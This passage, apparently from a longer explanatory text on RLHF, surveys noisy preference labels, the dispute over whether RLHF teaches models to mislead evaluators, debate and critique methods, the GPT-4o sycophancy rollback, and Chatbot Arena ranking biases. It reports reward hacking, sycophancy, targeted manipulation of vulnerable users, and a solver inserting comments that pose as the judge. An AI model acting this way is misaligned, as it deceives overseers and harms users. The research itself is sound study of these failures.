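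Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods follow the same type of curve as Gao's reinforcement learning when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because the policies exploited other features instead.

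### How noisy recent preference data are

Agreement between raters has not improved much since 2020. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests the social skills of language models, three people gave each example one of four labels. All three agreed on 39 per cent of the examples, only two agreed on 53 per cent, and all three disagreed on 8 per cent. Two raters picked at random would therefore agree about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they guessed. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80 per cent between people choosing the better of two replies.

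Published agreement rates can also depend on which examples the developers discard. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), the developers first dropped 23 per cent of the examples because the criteria were too vague or too specific. They then dropped 15 per cent because the small group of PhD students comparing the outputs could not reach a consensus.

People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two personalised replies they would rather receive, and ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same reply only 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent if they had first called one reply much better and 59 per cent if they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because they come from 75 comparisons, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between people may come from choices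 that the same person would not repeat.

Language models are more consistent than human raters. In *TaP*, they agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time. This could be because they make fewer random errors or because they share more biases. Their agreement with people was mostly around 80 per cent, which is not enough to show which explanation is right.

Estimates of the error rate vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons, at 39 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 20 per cent for most real data. Two independent raters who were each wrong 39 per cent of the time would agree on only 52 per cent of pairs, barely above the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. The higher estimate probably counts many close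 calls and differences of taste as errors.

### Correcting for wrong labels

If a developer knows the error rate, correcting for random errors is fairly easy. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes, assumes that each label has been reversed with probability ε and replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − ε) · L − ε · L′] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite one. In the earlier example, choosing A had a loss of 0.31 and choosing B a loss of 1.31. If A is really better and ε is 0.1, the corrected loss is 0.19 when the label is right and 1.44 when it is wrong. Nine labels at 0.19 and one at 1.44 average 0.31, which is what ten correct labels would have given. The correction fails at ε = 0.5, when the labels contain no information, just as a checker with J = 0 teaches a model nothing.

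Reward models can learn from labels with many random errors, even without any correction for them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on a standard test of choosing the better reply, and still scored 0.757 when half of its training labels were randomised.

These results have little bearing on the errors that Hosking and colleagues found. Researchers commonly simulate noisy raters by reversing a random share of the labels, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), but real mistakes are more common on some pairs than on others. If raters are wrong 10 per cent of the time in general but 60 per cent of the time when the worse reply sounds more confident, a single ε of 0.1 leaves the bias towards confidence in place. *Optimal Transport* calls learning from such uneven noise an open challenge and proposes a method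 for it. *CleanRM* (2026) combines noisy comparisons with a small number of clean ones. This seems more promising for a shared bias, because no amount of noisy data can reveal a mistake that nearly every rater makes, but it requires someone who can produce clean labels.

### Is disagreement an error at all?

All these corrections assume that every pair has a right answer, which many researchers reject for subjective tasks. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reviews work by several of them. Plank regards differences between raters as "human label variation", a real signal instead of noise. Davani and colleagues train a model to predict each rater's labels separately, which recovers minority views that a majority vote loses. Gordon and colleagues propose "jury learning", in which a developer decides how much weight each demographic group gets in the verdict. *Beyond Majority Voting*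 (2026) instead groups raters by how often they agree with each other. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), the common view is that developers should preserve disagreement and model it.

Averaging readers' preferences is a worry because training can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Suppose 60 per cent of readers prefer a short summary and 40 per cent a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the short one a reward only 0.41 higher. But the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β) and a common factor. If β is 0.05 and the two summaries were equally likely at the start, the short one ends up about 3,300 times as likely as the detailed one. Training usually stops before this point, but it pushes the policy in this direction.

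Developers can avoid some of this by keeping the individual labels. The HelpSteer2 dataset at first included only the average of its raters' scores, and the individual scores were released later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends releasing individual labels because a reward model can then learn how much people disagree. Even then, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out, a system may take account of diverse raters and still choose a single answer where several were acceptable.

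But factual errors are not matters of taste. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When somebody asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa. A rater who preferred the first answer would not have been expressing a minority value. Neither were the crowdworkers who overlooked errors in confident replies. Modelling each crowdworker's judgements separately would reproduce their mistakes more accurately but would not correct them.

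Readers can reasonably disagree about how short a summary should be, but not about facts such as whether the landlord sued the tenant. A single preference label combines a rater's taste with their judgement of the facts. Asking about them separately is an improvement, but the crowdworkers in Hosking's study answered a separate question about facts and still missed most of the errors. That question has to go to someone with the time and knowledge to check.

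Some labels may express neither a fact nor a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points to surveys in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many respondents seem to have had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Raters may do the same when choosing between two routine greetings. They may also interpret a question differently from one another. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they may disagree even though each is consistent. In that case the developer should clarify the question before modelling the raters.

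*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked raters' mouse movements to record how they read, notes that differences of opinion are hard to tell from low confidence and uneven quality. Repeating questions can at least identify unstable answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a collection of judgements about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. The excluded raters' errors leaned in one direction, so they had not cancelled out. But this doesn't prove that the new verdicts were better. People may be inconsistent about a question because they see good reasons on both sides, and removing them leaves the decision to those who are more certain.

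## Do models learn to mislead their raters? A disputed experiment

Hosking's crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in confident replies. Training could make this weakness more harmful if it teaches a model to make the kinds of mistakes that people overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. They reported that people accepted far more of a model's wrong answers after ordinary RLHF. Three other researchers later examined the code and argued that the training was not ordinary RLHF.

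### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that are easy to confuse:

- R* measures whether an answer is correct.
- R_human measures whether a person with limited time approves of it.
- R_train is the automatic score that training raises, usually a reward model's prediction of human approval.

Developers want a high R*, but measuring it takes experts with plenty of time, so they rely on the other two.

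The hypothesis is that human weaknesses carry over from one reward to the next. If the reward model learns to overrate smooth arguments as people do, the policy learns to write them, and they then persuade people too. This last step is not certain, because the policy may instead find something that only the reward model scores highly, such as the garbled summary about the "28yo dude" and his gymnastics, which any reader would reject. It is more dangerous if human approval rises along with R_train while R* does not change.

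### Long stories and hard programs

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model received a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Several people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. The second task used programming problems from the APPS collection. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

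For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models' replies. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude measure tracked human judgement quite well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between their verdicts and true correctness.

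The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and were first trained to imitate good answers. For the stories, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

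Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose and the evaluators made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, votes from the public | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
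| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions it failed. In the first experiment, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of them, depending on the experiment, which means a few gullible people did not distort the averages.

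Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and people's acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. So how persuasive wrong answers become under reinforcement learning depends on the reward.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before reinforcement learning, the model often gave poor arguments for its wrong answers. It quoted irrelevant passages, or began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its evidence looked better. In one story, the Belphins appear to be aliens who rule the Earth but are really robots. Both versions of the model answered that they were aliens. One evaluator noticed that the earlier version's quotation did not rule out robots, but another accepted the later version's quotations as proof.

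The model also supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote, "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

Programs changed in a similar way. The earlier model's faulty programs often failed the first test an evaluator tried, while the later model's passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the evaluator easily caught the faults in the earlier program, which passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests. The later program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

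A model can give misleading answers even if nothing inside it marks them as wrong. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad output from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model can produce a wrong answer and a persuasive argument for it without any internal sign of deceit.

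### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that when they repeated the training with the public-vote reward, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, which a model basing its answers on the stories would not do.

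The cause was in the training code, which cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and it rated the text insufficient in 86 to 88 per cent of the examples. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered 92 to 95 per cent of the questions correctly when given the full story.

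The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but only the parts of the story quoted in the argument.

This makes it impossible to reward the truth reliably. Suppose there were two versions of the Belphin story, one in which the Belphins are robots and one in which they are aliens, and the policy wrote the same argument for "aliens" in both, including an invented quotation. The reward model would receive the same text each time, so it would have to give the same reward, even though the argument is right in only one version. A judge who lacks the facts can reward an argument only for being plausible. Plausible arguments may have been right more often in the reward model's training data, but the policy can learn to write them without learning anything about the story.

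Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy did little better than guessing. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the full stories.

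It is less clear that the cut stories determined whether the model learned to mislead. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. Reward hacking in this sense had already disappeared in the run with the cut stories, so the newer model or the reasoning must have removed it. But Wen and colleagues' claim doesn't require accuracy to fall. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still be getting more persuasive, and only tests with human evaluators could show whether it is.

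The rerun covered only one of the three original experiments and had no human evaluators, so nobody knows how persuasive the 28 per cent of answers that were still wrong would have been. Suppose acceptance of wrong answers rose as it did in the original experiment, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still fall, from 24 per cent (0.51 × 0.467) to 20 per cent (0.28 × 0.702). A model's wrong answers can therefore become more convincing while the model misleads people less often, because fewer of its answers are wrong.

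### Was the set-up unrealistic?

The original researchers replied that the missing story was intentional. They said that real raters don't have time to check a long text, and that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. They added that training software commonly cuts long texts, particularly at companies with less computing power than the largest ones.

The first point has some merit. At an ordinary reading speed, 5,000 tokens take about fifteen minutes, so a rater with three minutes can read perhaps a fifth of the story. But even a hurried rater can look up a quotation, and the judges in the earlier research had other ways to check an argument. The paper also didn't mention that the reward model lacked the story or that the policy saw only a fragment. It presented the training as standard practice, and most readers would have assumed that the model could read the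 text it was answering questions about.

Cutting the policy's own text is harder to defend as realistic. A model that can't find out which answer is right can only learn to argue better. Developers sometimes train on questions their models can't answer, but they would try to avoid a dataset where six out of seven questions are like that.

The programming result is probably more reliable. The software cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, and most of the problems were complete. The result also has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on the cuts. Any program that passed two easy tests earned the reward, and the evaluators mostly wrote easy tests too, so training the model to pass the first kind prepared it to pass the second.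 A developer whose raters check only the easy cases should expect a similar result.

### How much of the claim survives

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how strongly the incentive acts in ordinary training with paid raters. The original numbers on the stories are a poor guide to that.

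Other experiments, including those in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), suggest that the effect doesn't depend on missing text. The paper reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 per cent of replies, a much larger share than before. In one of its tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. These are features of the wording, so they don't show how many people came to believe something false.

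*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test from Google DeepMind. A Gemini model was trained to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. Both saw the whole problem, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The model being trained learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that posed as the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments.

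This judge had every fact it needed but couldn't always work out what followed from them. A rater with three minutes and a long story is in a similar position, though a person would presumably notice a solution that pretends to be the judge. The comparison still suggests that training favours persuasion whenever a model can learn to sound right more easily than to be right. In the corrected version of the story experiment, it had become possible for the model to learn to answer correctly.

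### Written critiques and other help for raters

If raters lack the time or skill to find a mistake, another model could point it out. In earlier studies, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, did better than people working alone, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT by itself.

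In their own study, also at Google DeepMind, the researchers asked raters to check single sentences from Gemini's replies. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers varied how much of the assistant's work the raters saw, and looked at the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79.3 per cent correct, against 71.3) and no worse when it was wrong. Also seeing the reasoning and verdict persuaded raters whether the assistant was right or wrong, so they were correct about 85 per cent of the time when it was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations stopped helping, and showing them everything,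 including the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate overall.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, found the same kind of dependence. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a statement was true and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three unaided raters were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3 per cent, but they made different mistakes. Somebody who always knew which to trust would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

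Assistance reduced this advantage. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the unaided groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time. Groups who saw Sonnet's three best answers, in random order and each with a short justification, were right only 20.6 per cent of the time. A different kind of help from Gemini had nearly the same effect. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect, but the drop is large and occurred with both assistants. The drop is hard to see in the overall results because the assisted raters did better on questions the model got right. For training, the loss matters more than the gain, because developers most need raters to disagree with the model when it is wrong.

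### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Early results were best when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, because they were supplying facts the judge lacked. Several of those experiments used QuALITY, the same collection of stories. When the judge already had the text, debate helped much less consistently.

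Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people, who judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Talking to a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, left accuracy at about 50 per cent. However, the debate group had started below chance and ended only nine points above the adviser group, so the benefit may be smaller than the rise suggests. Majority votes among people who had read the same debate were somewhat more accurate, at 62.5 per cent.

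In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that debaters who used tactics such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards their own side, whether or not that side was right.

Developers would mostly use models as judges, because training needs more verdicts than people can supply. Experiments with model judges have had mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge but did not help most of the other models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem and another criticised it. In three of five pairings of models, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better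 than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. A single written critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Kenton and colleagues went further and used debate during training. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, which set the rewards for the solver and for a critic played by the same model. For example, if six of the eight favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. This rewarded the critic for exposing the solver's tricks. Without the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there for much longer. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered nearly half of the difference between training without the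 critic and training on the answer key.

But the critic was also learning to persuade the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words, which leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake. They had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got a higher reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely said a solution was correct. With an even weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solutions it was criticising.

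Each of these solutions had a final answer that was either right or wrong, though the judge didn't have the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one on subjective tasks. For example, if the critic calls a condolence letter cold and the writer calls it dignified, the judge can't look up a fact that would settle the disagreement.

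## Ratings from the public: GPT-4o and Chatbot Arena

Someone who asks an assistant for a condolence letter can judge some things that no critic or paid rater could look up, such as whether the colleague receiving it would welcome a joke about his father. Companies with millions of users can collect such judgements almost for free by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, or by showing two replies and asking which is better. But the user rates the reply before sending the letter, and the assistant's praise for her thoughtfulness may win her over more easily than a letter that suits the colleague.

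Developers use these quick reactions to train models and to rank them. Both uses went wrong publicly in April 2025. The first problem was with the ranking of Meta's Llama 4 on the site Chatbot Arena, and the second was with the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

### How an update made GPT-4o sycophantic

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always…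 a Genius!*

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". The longer account followed on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for being correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and so on. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

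Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.3, while the thumbs reward favours the flattering one by 0.5. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

0.3 · (1 − w) − 0.5 · w = 0.3 − 0.8w

With w at 0.2, the honest reply is still ahead by 0.14. Once w exceeds 0.375, training favours flattery.

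The primary reward also can't prevent changes that it doesn't measure. If it scores two replies equally because both are accurate, the thumbs reward determines which one training favors, even if its weight is tiny. An algorithm like GRPO would make this worse, because it rescales rewards so that a tiny difference has as much influence as a large one when nothing else differs.

OpenAI did not disclose its weights or its algorithm, and it described its account as an early assessment. It also published no comparison of models trained with one change at a time, so the thumbs reward is a likely but unproven cause. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

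### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and other skills. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the new version.

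The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on much the same signal as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how people use the model. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, and a test that counts them will show an improvement. The experts' impressions were vague, but they did not come from the same user feedback, so their doubts deserved more weight than OpenAI gave them.

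An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. If approval among that 2 per cent rose from 50 to 100 per cent, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which would look like a small success in an A/B test. Real users are more varied than simulated ones, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

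Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is closer to a real outcome, because a user may discover within a few months that the advice was bad. But a user who has enjoyed months of flattery may also be very satisfied.

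### How strongly people reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had looked for the same tendency in paid raters' choices. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF collection on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a regression to find which features predicted the raters' choices. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, but the raters also favoured truthful replies.

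Training can amplify an effect of this size, just as it can turn a modest majority preference for short summaries into a nearly unanimous one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a specific kind of bias in the labels predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that confirmed the misconception higher than a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. This was probably partly because it gave higher scores to longer, better-argued text, since corrections with an explanation usually outscored the persuasive reply. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the false reply still outscored the explained correction 45 per cent of the time.

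Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. They were judging replies to other people. Someone who rates a reply to her own question may well believe the misconception, which gives her a further reason to prefer the reply that confirms it.

Training against this reward model increased only some kinds of sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated the user's mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so imitation must also have contributed.

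*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated users' claims by whether they were valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user. In the table, a positive number means that people tended to choose the more agreeable reply. The number is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

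| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with their own requests | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people do not simply reward flattery, because much of the agreement they prefer is with valid claims. The exception in the table is Chatbot Arena, where visitors often preferred replies that supported invalid claims about morality or relationships. These visitors were the only judges with a personal stake in the answer, and people like to hear that they were right in a quarrel. But the three collections also contain different questions and replies, so the difference in judges may not fully explain the result.

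Newer models still agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited misplaced agreement. When a profile of the user came directly before the message, the models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often. A conversation with a different person also had an effect, while long neutral text slightly reduced agreement. One of OpenAI's remedies was to offer more personalisation. Letting users choose a blunter style might help, but giving the model more information about them could make it more agreeable.

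The study measured single replies, not their effects on the people who received them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work claiming that sycophancy can reinforce false or harmful beliefs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update responded to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* mentions a Reddit thread about psychosis that ChatGPT had supposedly induced. Its author would "love to know how often this actually happens", which individual reports like these can't show.

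### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 as an academic project. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, receives replies from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. By May 2025, according to LMArena, the site had collected more than three million votes on over 400 models.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, much as developers do when they train a reward model, but gives each model one score instead of scoring each reply. On its scale, leaving ties aside,

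P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

A model that is 400 points ahead should win ten times as often as it loses, but the gaps between the top models are far smaller. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology site, gives the scores for 16 to 22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. By the formula, voters would choose the leader over the seventh-placed model only 53 per cent of the time. The models from seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other, so votes between any two of them would split almost evenly.

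### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

Because voters choose between whole replies, a model can rise in the ranking by writing longer or prettier ones. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site tried to separate style from substance. It added the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression, so that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

where σ converts a number into a probability, β is a model's strength, z contains the differences in style and γ their effects. LMSYS first measures each difference relative to the total. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, and replies of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. It then puts the features on a common scale.

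Length mattered most, with an effect of 0.249 per unit on that scale, while each of the other features had an effect of about 0.03 or less. Between equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent. This is worth 43 Arena points, more than the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026. Controlling for style changed the order considerably:

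| Model (August 2024) | Original rank | Rank after controlling for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The corrected ranking may still be wrong. If a reply is longer because it explains its reasoning, the regression may attribute part of its quality to style. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

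Tone also affects votes. In a later analysis, Arena found that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Arena voters may also share a bias reported in *Style Over Substance* (2025), where annotators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick entered the ranking in second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that it fell to fifth when the site controlled for style. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta did not make clear that the result wasn't for the model people could download.

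The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They also added the version Meta had actually released, which ranked below several older models, in 32nd place according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

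The experimental version dropped three places when Arena controlled for style, but the released version was thirty places lower. Either the two versions also differed in substance, or Meta's tuning pleased voters in ways that can't be measured by counting tokens, headings and bullet points. Cheerfulness was probably one of them, since the experimental version also dropped when Arena controlled for tone and emojis.

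### The best of 27 variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of the year. A developer could release the variant with the best score and leave the others unpublished. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had submitted its own models.

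This raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some will be too high by luck and others too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the top scorer of two identical models will score 0.56 standard errors too high on average, the top scorer of 27 about two, and the top scorer of 50 about 2.25.

How many points this adds depends on the number of votes. In August 2026, IT之家 listed a margin of error of ±6 for a model with 17,799 votes. If this is the usual 95 per cent margin, the standard error is about 3 points, and with 3,000 votes it would be about 7.5. The best of 27 would then score about 15 points too high. That is equivalent to winning only 2 percentage points more often against an equal opponent, but in November 2026 first and third place were only 14 points apart.

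Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The operators correctly replied that this was ordinary statistical noise. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

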